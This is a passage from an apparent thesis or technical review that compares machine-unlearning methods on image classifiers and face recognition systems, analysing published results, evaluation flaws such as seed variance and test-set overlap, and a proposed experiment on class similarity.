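| SVD | 97.20 | 50.0 | 39.6 | 79.30 |
| Random relabelling | 94.99 | 34.3 | 8.9 | 96.79 |
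| Gradient ascent | 96.70 | 18.1 | 13.5 | 84.47 |
| SCRUB | 85.01 | 8.8 | 6.7 | 71.91 |
| SalUn | 96.33 | 5.2 | 4.0 | 97.50 |
| Tilted ReWeighting | 97.65 | 82.1 | 69.5 | 71.12 |

SalUn is within four points of the retrained model on the usual attack but 84 points away on the nearest-class test. It relabels the images to be forgotten at random, so only about one automobile in nine gets "truck" as its training label. Training on the other eight lowers the truck score. Fine-tuning does best among the existing methods, as the CoUn results suggest it would, but its retain accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 85.60%, compared with 94.83% for the retrained models.

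SCRUB is among the worst methods on the nearest-class test but among the best on U-LiRA. Evidently, a model's score for one neighbouring class can distinguish it from a retrained model even when its predictions as a whole are harder to tell apart, so a good result on either test alone is weak evidence that the two models match.

The main experiments assume an attacker who knows which class to test and can retrain three models on the retained training data. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram (2025) also tried a weaker attacker in *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting*, an expanded paper on the same test. They split the CIFAR-10 training images in two, trained the target model on one part, and let the attacker retrain a single model on the other. That retrained model classified 83.1% of automobiles as trucks, compared with 66.8% after fine-tuning, 26.1% after random relabelling and 2.11% after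 SalUn. The attacker therefore doesn't need the original training data, but still needs labelled images of the forgotten class and similar classes.

### Training the model to favour similar classes

The remedy in the thesis, Tilted ReWeighting, gives each forget image a target that imitates the retrained model. It starts with the same targets as DELETE, the original model's probabilities rescaled without the forget class. It then multiplies each of them by a factor that grows with the class's similarity to the forget class, and rescales again:

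q(y | x) = p̃(y | x) × exp(βs_y) / Σ_j p̃(j | x) × exp(βs_j)

Here p̃(y | x) is the rescaled probability of label y for image x, and s_y is the similarity of y to the forget class, computed from the angle between the two labels' weights in the last layer. β sets the strength of the tilt, and the sum runs over the retained classes. Among all distributions with the same average similarity to the forget class, p̃ is the closest to the original model's probabilities. The method trains on the forget images with p̃ as the target and on the retained images with their normal labels.

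The default β of 10 changes the targets only modestly. For automobiles, it raises the relative weight of "truck" from 0.11, an equal share among nine classes, to 0.15. A rescaled probability of 50% for "truck" then becomes a target of about 59%.

This small change has a large effect on the nearest-class test. With β = 0, which leaves the rescaled probabilities unchanged, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues found that the trained model accepted only 47.2% of automobiles as trucks. With β = 10 it accepted 82.1%, closer to the retrained model's 90.1%, while retain accuracy barely changed, from 94.35% to 94.28%. A higher percentage is not always better, since at β = 20 the test result rose to 98.6%, above the retrained model's, and retain accuracy fell to 77.67%.

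The result for β = 0 also shows a weakness in the targets that DELETE uses. These targets divide the removed class's probability among the other classes in proportion to the original model's outputs. Given an image of an automobile, a retrained model favours the truck class more strongly than this, because it never had to learn to tell automobiles from trucks.

On CIFAR-100, the forgotten images spread over more classes. After Tilted ReWeighting removed "willow tree", the model labelled 25% of the willow images "palm tree", 17% "forest" and 14% "oak tree". "Forest" belongs to a different superclass from the trees, so a list of neighbours based only on superclasses would omit it.

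Tilted ReWeighting has an advantage on the nearest-class test because it trains the model to do almost exactly what the test measures. The advantage nearly disappears under the U-LiRA attack, which is a more independent check. The attack's accuracy is 71.12% against Tilted ReWeighting, 71.91% against SCRUB and 72.57% against fine-tuning. All three are well above the 50% expected from guessing, so the attack can still often distinguish these models from retrained ones.

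### Whether retraining is the right target

A retrained model depends on its random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training images. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024) therefore defines success by how close the distribution of models from an unlearning method is to the distribution of models from retraining. A single retrained model is one sample from its distribution, so an unlearned model can differ from it even when unlearning has succeeded.

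How much the variation between retrained models matters depends on the measure. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues repeated the nearest-class test for automobiles with three retrained models and found a standard deviation of about one point, far too small to explain SalUn's result. Accuracy on rockets varies more between retrained models, with a standard deviation of 8.34 points for the Vision Transformer. Agreement on individual images may vary even more, but a comparison with only one retrained model can't show whether it does.

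The unlearned models often vary more than the retrained ones. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, trained ResNet-18 models with 75 seeds and ran each unlearning method ten times on each model. They split the variance of a score into a part from training, σ²_train, and a part from unlearning, σ²_unlearn. With I trained models and J unlearning runs on each, the variance of the average score is

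(σ²_train + σ²_unlearn / J) / I

With SSD's published code, training contributed an average variance of 120.0 to retain accuracy, and unlearning contributed 40.4. The retain accuracy from one unlearning run on one model therefore has a standard deviation of 12.7 points. Averaging ten runs on the same model reduces this only to 11.1, while averaging one run on each of ten models reduces it to 4.0. Many papers repeat only the unlearning, so most of the uncertainty remains.

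Lanyon and colleagues also corrected an error in that code that biased the importance scores and made repeated runs differ. Even after the fix, SSD's results varied greatly between trained models. Random relabelling was far more stable, and variation in training gave its retain accuracy a standard deviation of about 0.2 points. These figures are for accuracy, so they don't show how much the labels assigned to forgotten images change with the seed.

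Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, raise a deeper objection. They consider models that train on several datasets in stages, and unlearning methods that use only gradients from the forget set. Two models may have seen the same data in a different order and so have different weights. For a linear model under gradient ascent, the difference after t steps is

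Δθ_t = (I + M)^t Δθ_0

In this formula, Δθ_0 is the difference before unlearning, I is the identity matrix, and M depends on the step size and the forget data. In one dimension with M = 0.1, each step multiplies the difference by 1.1, so after 20 steps it is 6.7 times as large. The two models eventually move too far apart for both to be close to the same retrained model. In experiments with language models, Yu and colleagues found that training order also affected what replaced the forgotten responses.

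The proof has limited relevance to the CIFAR results because most of those classifiers are trained in one stage on shuffled images, and because it doesn't cover methods that use retained images, such as fine-tuning and Tilted ReWeighting. It is more relevant to gradient ascent on a face model that learnt some people first and others later.

Matching a retrained model exactly can be the wrong goal for some owners. A face classifier with a fixed list of names has to assign one of them to a photo of a removed person, and a retrained classifier will tend to assign a lookalike's name. If the classifier controls a door, its owner would rather have an uncertain prediction that the system can reject. Bad Teacher's near-random outputs suit this owner better, although an outsider who can query the model might notice that they are unusual.

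## Whether face datasets are harder in practice

In published results, some methods did worse on face datasets than on CIFAR and others did better, although results on faces should be worse if similar classes are hard to separate. Part of the evidence comes from photographs that the models had probably trained on.

### Removing one person from Pins

In 2023, SSD worked about as well on Pins as on CIFAR-100. Foster and colleagues removed five people, one at a time, and SSD brought forget accuracy to zero for all of them. Average retain accuracy fell from 98.52% to 98.42%. That was 1.58 points below retraining, compared with 1.71 for CIFAR-100's "rocket" class, and nearly all of the gap on Pins arose because the retrained model reached 100.00%, above the original. UNSIR clearly failed on Pins, where the model still recognised 90.53% of the removed people's photographs, compared with 28.66%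 of the rockets.

In 2026, Andreou and colleagues removed five people and trained new models with ten different seeds. The table shows their results beside the earlier ones. "Retain" is the difference from the retrained model's retain accuracy, in percentage points, and "forget" is forget accuracy in per cent.

| Method | 2023, ResNet-18: retain | Forget | 2026, ResNet-18: retain | Forget | 2026, Vision Transformer: retain | Forget |
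|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random relabelling | −0.01 | 0 | +2.58 | 0 | +0.20 | 0 |
| Bad Teacher | −3.28 | 0.13 | −2.35 | 0.26 | −0.88 | 17.90 |
| SSD | −1.58 | 0 | −9.14 | 1.97 | −2.40 | 0 |
| LFSSD | – | – | −3.66 | 0 | −3.88 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning | −0.28 | 4.32 | +2.52 | 29.22 | −22.66 | 0.03 |
| UNSIR | −0.11 | 90.53 | +2.51 | 89.44 | −0.31 | 35.52 |

On ResNet-18, the two studies have similar results for random relabelling, Bad Teacher and UNSIR, but not for SSD or fine-tuning. SSD's loss of 9.14 points has a standard deviation of 7.43 points between seeds. The 2023 loss of 1.58 points is only about one standard deviation away, so a researcher who trained a single model could easily have got either result. Fine-tuning's forget accuracy of 29.22% has a standard deviation of 5.21 points, and the 2023 figure of 4.32% is almost five standard deviations lower, so the length or intensity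 of the fine-tuning probably differed between the studies.

SSD's average forget accuracy of 1.97% comes almost entirely from one seed. Ten non-negative values that average 1.97 can have a standard deviation of at most 6.23, and they reach it only when nine of them are zero. The reported standard deviation is 6.22, so forget accuracy must have been almost zero in nine of the seeds and about 20% in the tenth. Each seed's value is an average over five people, so the most likely explanation is that one of the fifty removals failed almost completely.

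The methods rank differently on the Vision Transformer. Measured by the gap to retraining, SSD rises from fourth to second and Bad Teacher falls from second to fourth. Fine-tuning made the model forget the removed people but lowered its accuracy on everyone else by 22.66 points, with a standard deviation of 23.47. Fine-tuning trains on those remaining people, so the likely cause is a learning rate too high for a pretrained network. The same thing happened on a non-face dataset in 2023, when fine-tuning lowered the transformer's retain accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 88.88% to 80.82%.

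UNSIR's failure also looks less specific to faces once the transformer is included. On that network, it left 35.52% of the face photographs recognisable in 2026, compared with 65.32% of the rockets and 83.94% of the mushrooms in 2023. It did worse on faces only with the other network.

Andreou and colleagues don't state which α and λ they used for SSD. They matched their set-up to the published code, so they may have used the 2023 face settings and may also have kept the error Lanyon and colleagues found in that code.

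Their test of random removal shows that the choice of forget set can matter a lot even when the faces stay the same. After they used SSD to remove 0.1% of the photographs, scattered over many people, the ResNet-18's accuracy was 17.73%, far worse than after the removal of a whole person. Likeness between people can't explain this difference, but the forget share might. SSD's limit on α is about 105 for one person and nearly 1,000 for 0.1% of the photographs. If the researchers used the same α for both, it was far too low for the smaller request, and SSD shrank many weights the model needed.

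### Whether the Pins scores come from new photographs

Andreou and colleagues write that they score class removal on held-out photographs, but their results for random removal suggest that the Pins models had trained on nearly all of the test photographs. The evidence is in the arithmetic:

1. The framework removes 0.1% of the training photographs, rounded up to a whole number.
2. Every forget accuracy in this test is a multiple of 1/180, and the smallest above zero is 0.56%. With ten seeds, that means 18 photographs per run.
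3. For 0.1% to round up to 18, the training set must contain between 17,001 and 18,000 photographs.
4. Pins has 17,534 photographs in total, which leaves at most 533 for testing, or about five per person.

The accuracies fit this explanation. The retrained ResNet-18 recognised 97.69% of the supposed test photographs but only 88.33% of the 18 that had been left out of training. For the transformer, the figures were 98.58% and 90.00%. Random relabelling also scored 100.00% on the retained people in every seed, which would be very unusual for new photographs shrunk to 32×32 pixels. Foster and colleagues' retrained model also scored 100.00%, so their results probably have the same problem.

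Retain accuracy on Pins is therefore a poor measure of how well a model recognises new photographs of the people it keeps. If unlearning one person made the model worse at recognising new pictures of a lookalike, accuracy on memorised pictures might not change. The high scores on Pins give no reason to think that faces are hard, but they are only weak evidence that faces are easy.

The overlap would also explain why the membership inference attack failed to distinguish between the methods. When a whole person was removed, every method's attack score on both networks was within 5 percentage points of the retrained model's. This was true even of UNSIR on the ResNet-18, which still recognised 89.44% of the removed people's photographs. Andreou and colleagues suggest that the methods may offer similar privacy or that the attack may be too weak on Pins. The attack learns by comparing training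 photographs with test photographs, so it has little to learn from if the two sets are nearly the same. It was already weak in 2023, when it classified only 34.38% of the forget photographs as training data for the original model, compared with 93.40% of the rockets.

On the transformer, activation distance does separate the methods. SSD is closest to the retrained model on the removed people, at 0.42. Random relabelling has the best accuracies on Pins, but its predictions for the removed people are furthest from the retrained model's, at 0.81.

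### Removing one person from VGGFace2

The experiments on VGGFace2 use separate test photographs. Two groups ran the same methods on faces and on objects. Zhou and colleagues removed one of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 and one person from a set of ten. Fang and colleagues removed four of the 200 classes in Tiny-ImageNet and one person from a set of 200. The table shows the gap in test accuracy between each method and retraining, calculated from the accuracies they reported. All the methods in the table use only the forget images.

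| Method | CIFAR-10 | 10 people | Tiny-ImageNet | 200 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random relabelling | 14.62 | 1.67 | 15.77 | 16.14 |
| Gradient ascent | 26.88 | 6.22 | 28.99 | 11.87 |
| SalUn | 35.52 | 12.22 | 17.95 | 7.70 |
| Learn to Unlearn | 13.78 | 7.56 | 9.75 | 8.88 |
| DELETE | 0.17 | 1.22 | 8.63 | 8.64 |

The gap is smaller for faces in seven of these ten comparisons and larger by at most about one point in the other three. The ten-person experiment uses the same network, number of classes and forget share as the CIFAR-10 experiment. However, Zhou and colleagues had pretrained the face model on other people, and it received far fewer updates during unlearning because its forget class was smaller.

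Percentage points may understate the damage on faces, because the face models make so few mistakes to begin with. The retrained model misidentified 1.79% of the test photographs of the 199 retained people. After DELETE the figure was 4.85%, 2.7 times as high. On Tiny-ImageNet, DELETE raised the error rate only from 24.56% to 26.69%. The relative increase isn't larger on faces with every method, though. With random relabelling, errors rose 3.7-fold on CIFAR-10 and 2.5-fold on the ten people.

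The 200-person result comes from unlearning one person in one run. That person has 197 test photographs, so DELETE's forget accuracy of 5.58% means the model still classified 11 of them correctly, and SalUn's 5.08% means 10. Access to the retained photographs had a larger effect than most differences between methods. Training on them as well reduced the gap from 16.14 to 3.55 points for random relabelling and from 7.70 to 1.21 for SalUn.

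LOFT, the method that Fang and colleagues propose, depends directly on how much the forget class shares with the others. It leaves the network unchanged and inserts a projection just before the last layer, which keeps only a few directions of the features. It chooses these directions, the columns of a matrix U, to minimise

J = (Tr(UᵀΣ_f U) / Tr Σ_f)² + (1 − Tr(UᵀΣ_r U) / Tr Σ_r)²

Σ_f and Σ_r are the covariance matrices of the forget and retained features, which describe how the features vary, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first bracket is the share of the forget class's variation that remains, and the second is the share of the retained classes' variation that is lost. If 10% remains and 20% is lost, J is 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05. When a removed person's photographs vary in the same directions as everyone else's, no choice of U can make both terms small.

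LOFT's gap was 4.50 points on faces and 1.67 on Tiny-ImageNet. Greater similarity between the face classes could explain the larger gap, but the two tests also used different networks, and LOFT kept 21 of 2,048 feature directions for faces and 250 of 768 for Tiny-ImageNet. The comparison therefore can't show whether similarity caused the difference.

The same researchers also removed "fear" from a model that recognises seven emotions. The original model correctly labelled only 56.76% of the test photographs of fear. This class is therefore close to others by the confusion measure, though it also has only 281 training photographs. LOFT still matched the retrained model on both test accuracies, and Learn to Unlearn came within 2.22 points.

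### Removing more people later

Faces look harder for some methods when unlearning requests arrive one after another. Park and colleagues removed three classes in each of three rounds from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 and a ResNet-50 trained on 100 people in VGGFace2. The first two columns of results give retain accuracy after the first and third rounds, and the last two give accuracy after the third round on classes removed in the earlier rounds. Boundary Shrink trains the model to give each forget image the label of a nearby class.

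| Method | CIFAR-100, retained | Faces, retained | CIFAR-100, removed earlier | Faces, removed earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 76.60 → 77.20 | 96.66 → 96.67 | 0 | 0 |
| SSD | 68.49 → 37.89 | 85.49 → 1.98 | 3.39 | 0 |
| Boundary Shrink | 63.22 → 51.72 | 85.15 → 40.69 | 36.72 | 11.18 |
| Fine-tuning | 76.73 → 71.95 | 95.39 → 85.04 | 0 | 0 |
| SalUn | 71.97 → 71.55 | 94.05 → 92.83 | 16.78 | 17.65 |
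| Gradient ascent | 64.28 → 64.65 | 88.91 → 90.69 | 65.39 | 93.17 |
| SCRUB | 77.22 → 78.03 | 95.30 → 95.42 | 1.17 | 4.14 |
| SAFER | 75.69 → 77.29 | 94.90 → 95.53 | 0 | 0 |

After three rounds, SSD's face model was barely better than guessing among the 91 people who remained. On CIFAR-100, SSD kept about half of its accuracy, though with a standard deviation of 29.77 points across three runs. Boundary Shrink and fine-tuning also lost more accuracy on faces. But on faces, SalUn and gradient ascent stayed closer to the retrained model than they did on CIFAR-100.

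SSD has no repair step, so damage accumulates with each request, possibly faster in the deeper ResNet-50. After the first round, SSD was only 11 points below retraining on faces and 8 points below on CIFAR-100, so most of the difference between the datasets appeared later. The α setting also matters because three people are about 3% of the data, which puts SSD's limit on α near 33. The α of 50 from the Pins experiments would therefore have selected few weights or none.

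Some people became recognisable again after the model had forgotten them. Gradient ascent left 36.32% of the first three people's test photographs recognisable after the first round and 92.36% after the second. Later rounds do not use those people's photographs, so nothing keeps the model from drifting back. SAFER, the method that Park and colleagues propose, tries to leave a safety margin. For an image whose original label is y, the margin is

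UM = ℓ_y − max ℓ_k, over all labels k other than y

where ℓ is the score the model gives a label. If a removed person's own label scores 2 and the best other label scores 5, the margin is −3, and later edits can shift the scores somewhat before the old name returns. SAFER trains the forget images towards random mixtures of retained labels to make the margin negative, and it also keeps each retained class's features close together. It had no trouble with faces.

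The results of the three rounds look different on MUFAC, where the model predicts age and each round removes 20 people. In the third round, the retrained Vision Transformer, which had never seen the newly removed people's photographs, gave the right age group for 72.37% of them. SCRUB and fine-tuning scored 100%, so they had apparently forgotten nothing about those photographs, while SalUn scored 29.21%, much lower than the retrained model.

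### Systems that compare faces

Face recognition systems that compare photographs turn each one into a list of numbers called an embedding. Given a new photograph, they search a gallery for the photographs whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity to the new one's. Such a system can find people who were never in its training data, because it has learnt from photographs of other people to give photographs of the same person similar embeddings. Retraining the system without a person's photographs therefore doesn't stop it from finding that person, so researchers have to test the search itself.

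In *Face Identity Unlearning for Retrieval via Embedding Dispersion*, Zakharov (2025) tested unlearning methods on this task. The network was trained first on a very large face collection and then on CelebA. Each experiment removed ten people, using about 15 photographs of each person for unlearning and 15 for testing. The results are averages over three such groups.

Rank-1 is the percentage of searches whose top result shows the right person. Mean average precision (mAP) takes the whole ranking into account. Suppose the gallery holds two other photographs of someone, and a search ranks them first and fourth. The fraction of correct results is 1/1 at the first match and 2/4 at the second, so the average precision is (1/1 + 2/4) / 2 = 0.75. The mAP is the mean of this over all searches. The table also gives the average cosine between photographs of the same removed person. The last column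 is the mAP for people in a separate dataset, whom the model should still be able to find.

| Method | Accuracy on removed people | Average cosine | mAP | Rank-1 | mAP, other people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.20 | 0.615 | 88.70 | 98.17 | 91.00 |
| Random relabelling | 0 | 0.615 | 87.73 | 98.17 | 90.00 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.57 | 0.605 | 86.80 | 98.17 | 89.40 |
| Boundary Shrink | 5.33 | 0.255 | 60.23 | 96.53 | 88.47 |
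| Dispersion | 0.80 | 0.089 | 17.83 | 67.37 | 89.20 |
| Hard dispersion | 1.33 | 0.086 | 16.00 | 65.87 | 89.20 |

Random relabelling succeeds perfectly when measured by accuracy, yet the search finds the removed people almost as easily as before. Presumably their photographs moved away from the position the model had linked to their name but stayed close to one another. Zakharov also tried other settings for the existing methods, but most either left the removed people easy to find or ruined the search for everyone.

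The dispersion method pushes the photographs of one person apart. For each pair of embeddings x_i and x_j of the same person, both scaled to length 1, the loss is

max(0, m + x_i · x_j)

With the margin m at 0.2, a pair with a cosine of 0.6 has a loss of 0.8, and a pair at −0.2 or below has none. The hard version applies this loss only to the most similar other photograph of the person in each batch. The average cosine among 15 vectors cannot be lower than −1/14 (about −0.07), so an average of 0.086 means the photographs are nearly as scattered as they could be.

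Even so, about two searches in three returned the right person first. Zakharov attributes this partly to near-duplicate photographs, which any network will place close together. Adding 75,000 photographs of other people to the gallery lowered Rank-1 to 56.33% for the hard version. So someone with one picture of a removed person would often find another, but rarely all of them.

On VGGFace2, which had about 145 photographs per person for unlearning, the same method lowered mAP from 89.40% to 1.53% and Rank-1 from 97.93% to 51.60%. It also harmed recognition of other people more than it had on CelebA. In the enlarged gallery, their mAP fell from 70.10% to 57.30%, compared with 67.03% after the removals from CelebA. Zakharov changed only the batch size for VGGFace2, and suggests that tuning the settings and training on retained photographs would help.

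### Whether anyone measured how alike the people were

None of these six studies measured how similar the removed people were to those who remained, although Foster and colleagues chose SSD's face settings with that similarity in mind.

Zakharov found that some people were harder to forget than others, and that the number of photographs per person did not explain why. The similarity between each removed person and their closest lookalike in the training data might explain some of the variation, but Zakharov did not test this. Zakharov made a similar comparison, between the removed people's average embeddings and those of people in the gallery, but only to check that nobody appeared in both.

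Park and colleagues calculated the Davies–Bouldin index, which could help test whether people with close neighbours are harder to remove, but they used it to check whether the retained classes stayed separate after each round. For two classes, the calculation divides the sum of their spreads by the distance between their centres. For example, two people whose classes have spreads of 1 and 2 score 0.5 if the centres are 6 apart and 1 if they are 3 apart. Each class gets its highest score with any other class, and the index is the average of those scores.

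The models' accuracies suggest that people are easier to tell apart than the CIFAR-100 classes. The retrained models of Park and colleagues correctly classified about 97% of the test photographs of faces and 77% of those in CIFAR-100. The ResNet-50 that Fang and colleagues trained on 200 people scored 98.15%. Faces may share more features than objects do and still be easy for a trained network to separate, particularly in sharper photographs, so it is better to measure how similar classes are than to judge by eye.

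### An experiment that would isolate similarity

A fair comparison could use 100 people from VGGFace2 and the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, with 400 training and 100 test photographs for every class. VGGFace2 has enough people with that many photographs. All images would be 32×32 pixels, and the same network would be trained from random weights with the same recipe on both datasets. The forget share would be 1% in both, so SSD's limit on α would be 100.

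Researchers would then choose the forget classes by their distance to the nearest other class. They could average the original model's features for each class, find each average's highest cosine similarity to any other class's average, and rank the classes by that similarity. Taking ten classes each from the top, middle and bottom of the ranking would cover the range. Features vary between trained models, so researchers should average the ranking over several training seeds. They should also fix the list of classes before unlearning anything.

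Classes with close neighbours may differ in other ways too, such as how varied their photographs are. A second test avoids this problem by keeping the forget class the same and changing its neighbour. One model would train on a person, their closest lookalike and 98 others. Another would train on the same people, but with the lookalike replaced by someone who looks different from the person. Both models would then unlearn the person. Because the removed photographs are identical, they could not explain any difference in forget accuracy or overall damage. VGGFace2 offers more possible lookalikes than CIFAR-100 does similar classes, because it has thousands of people and CIFAR-100 has only 100 classes.

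Each method needs to be tuned separately on each dataset, with the same number of combinations of settings tried each time. The classes used for tuning should range from isolated ones to ones with close neighbours. Otherwise a method tuned on an isolated class, as SSD was on "rocket", could fail on a class with close neighbours merely because its settings were too aggressive. Neither the classes nor the images used for tuning should appear in the final test.

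The main measure would be how much accuracy the nearest class loses compared with a model retrained with the same recipe. Averaging over ten forget classes would reduce the chance variation in this loss from about four points to about 1.3. The difference between two such ten-class averages would have a standard error of about 1.8 points, so a real difference of five points would usually show. Variation between seeds adds more uncertainty. If SSD varies as much as it did on Pins, its average over ten seeds has a standard error of 2.3 points, so ten seeds is about the minimum.

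If similarity makes unlearning hard, the loss should grow with the cosine in both datasets, and people and objects with equally close neighbours should lose about the same amount. A larger loss for faces at every level of similarity would suggest that something else about faces makes them harder to unlearn. If tuning removes most of the loss even for the classes with the closest neighbours, the settings explain the loss better.
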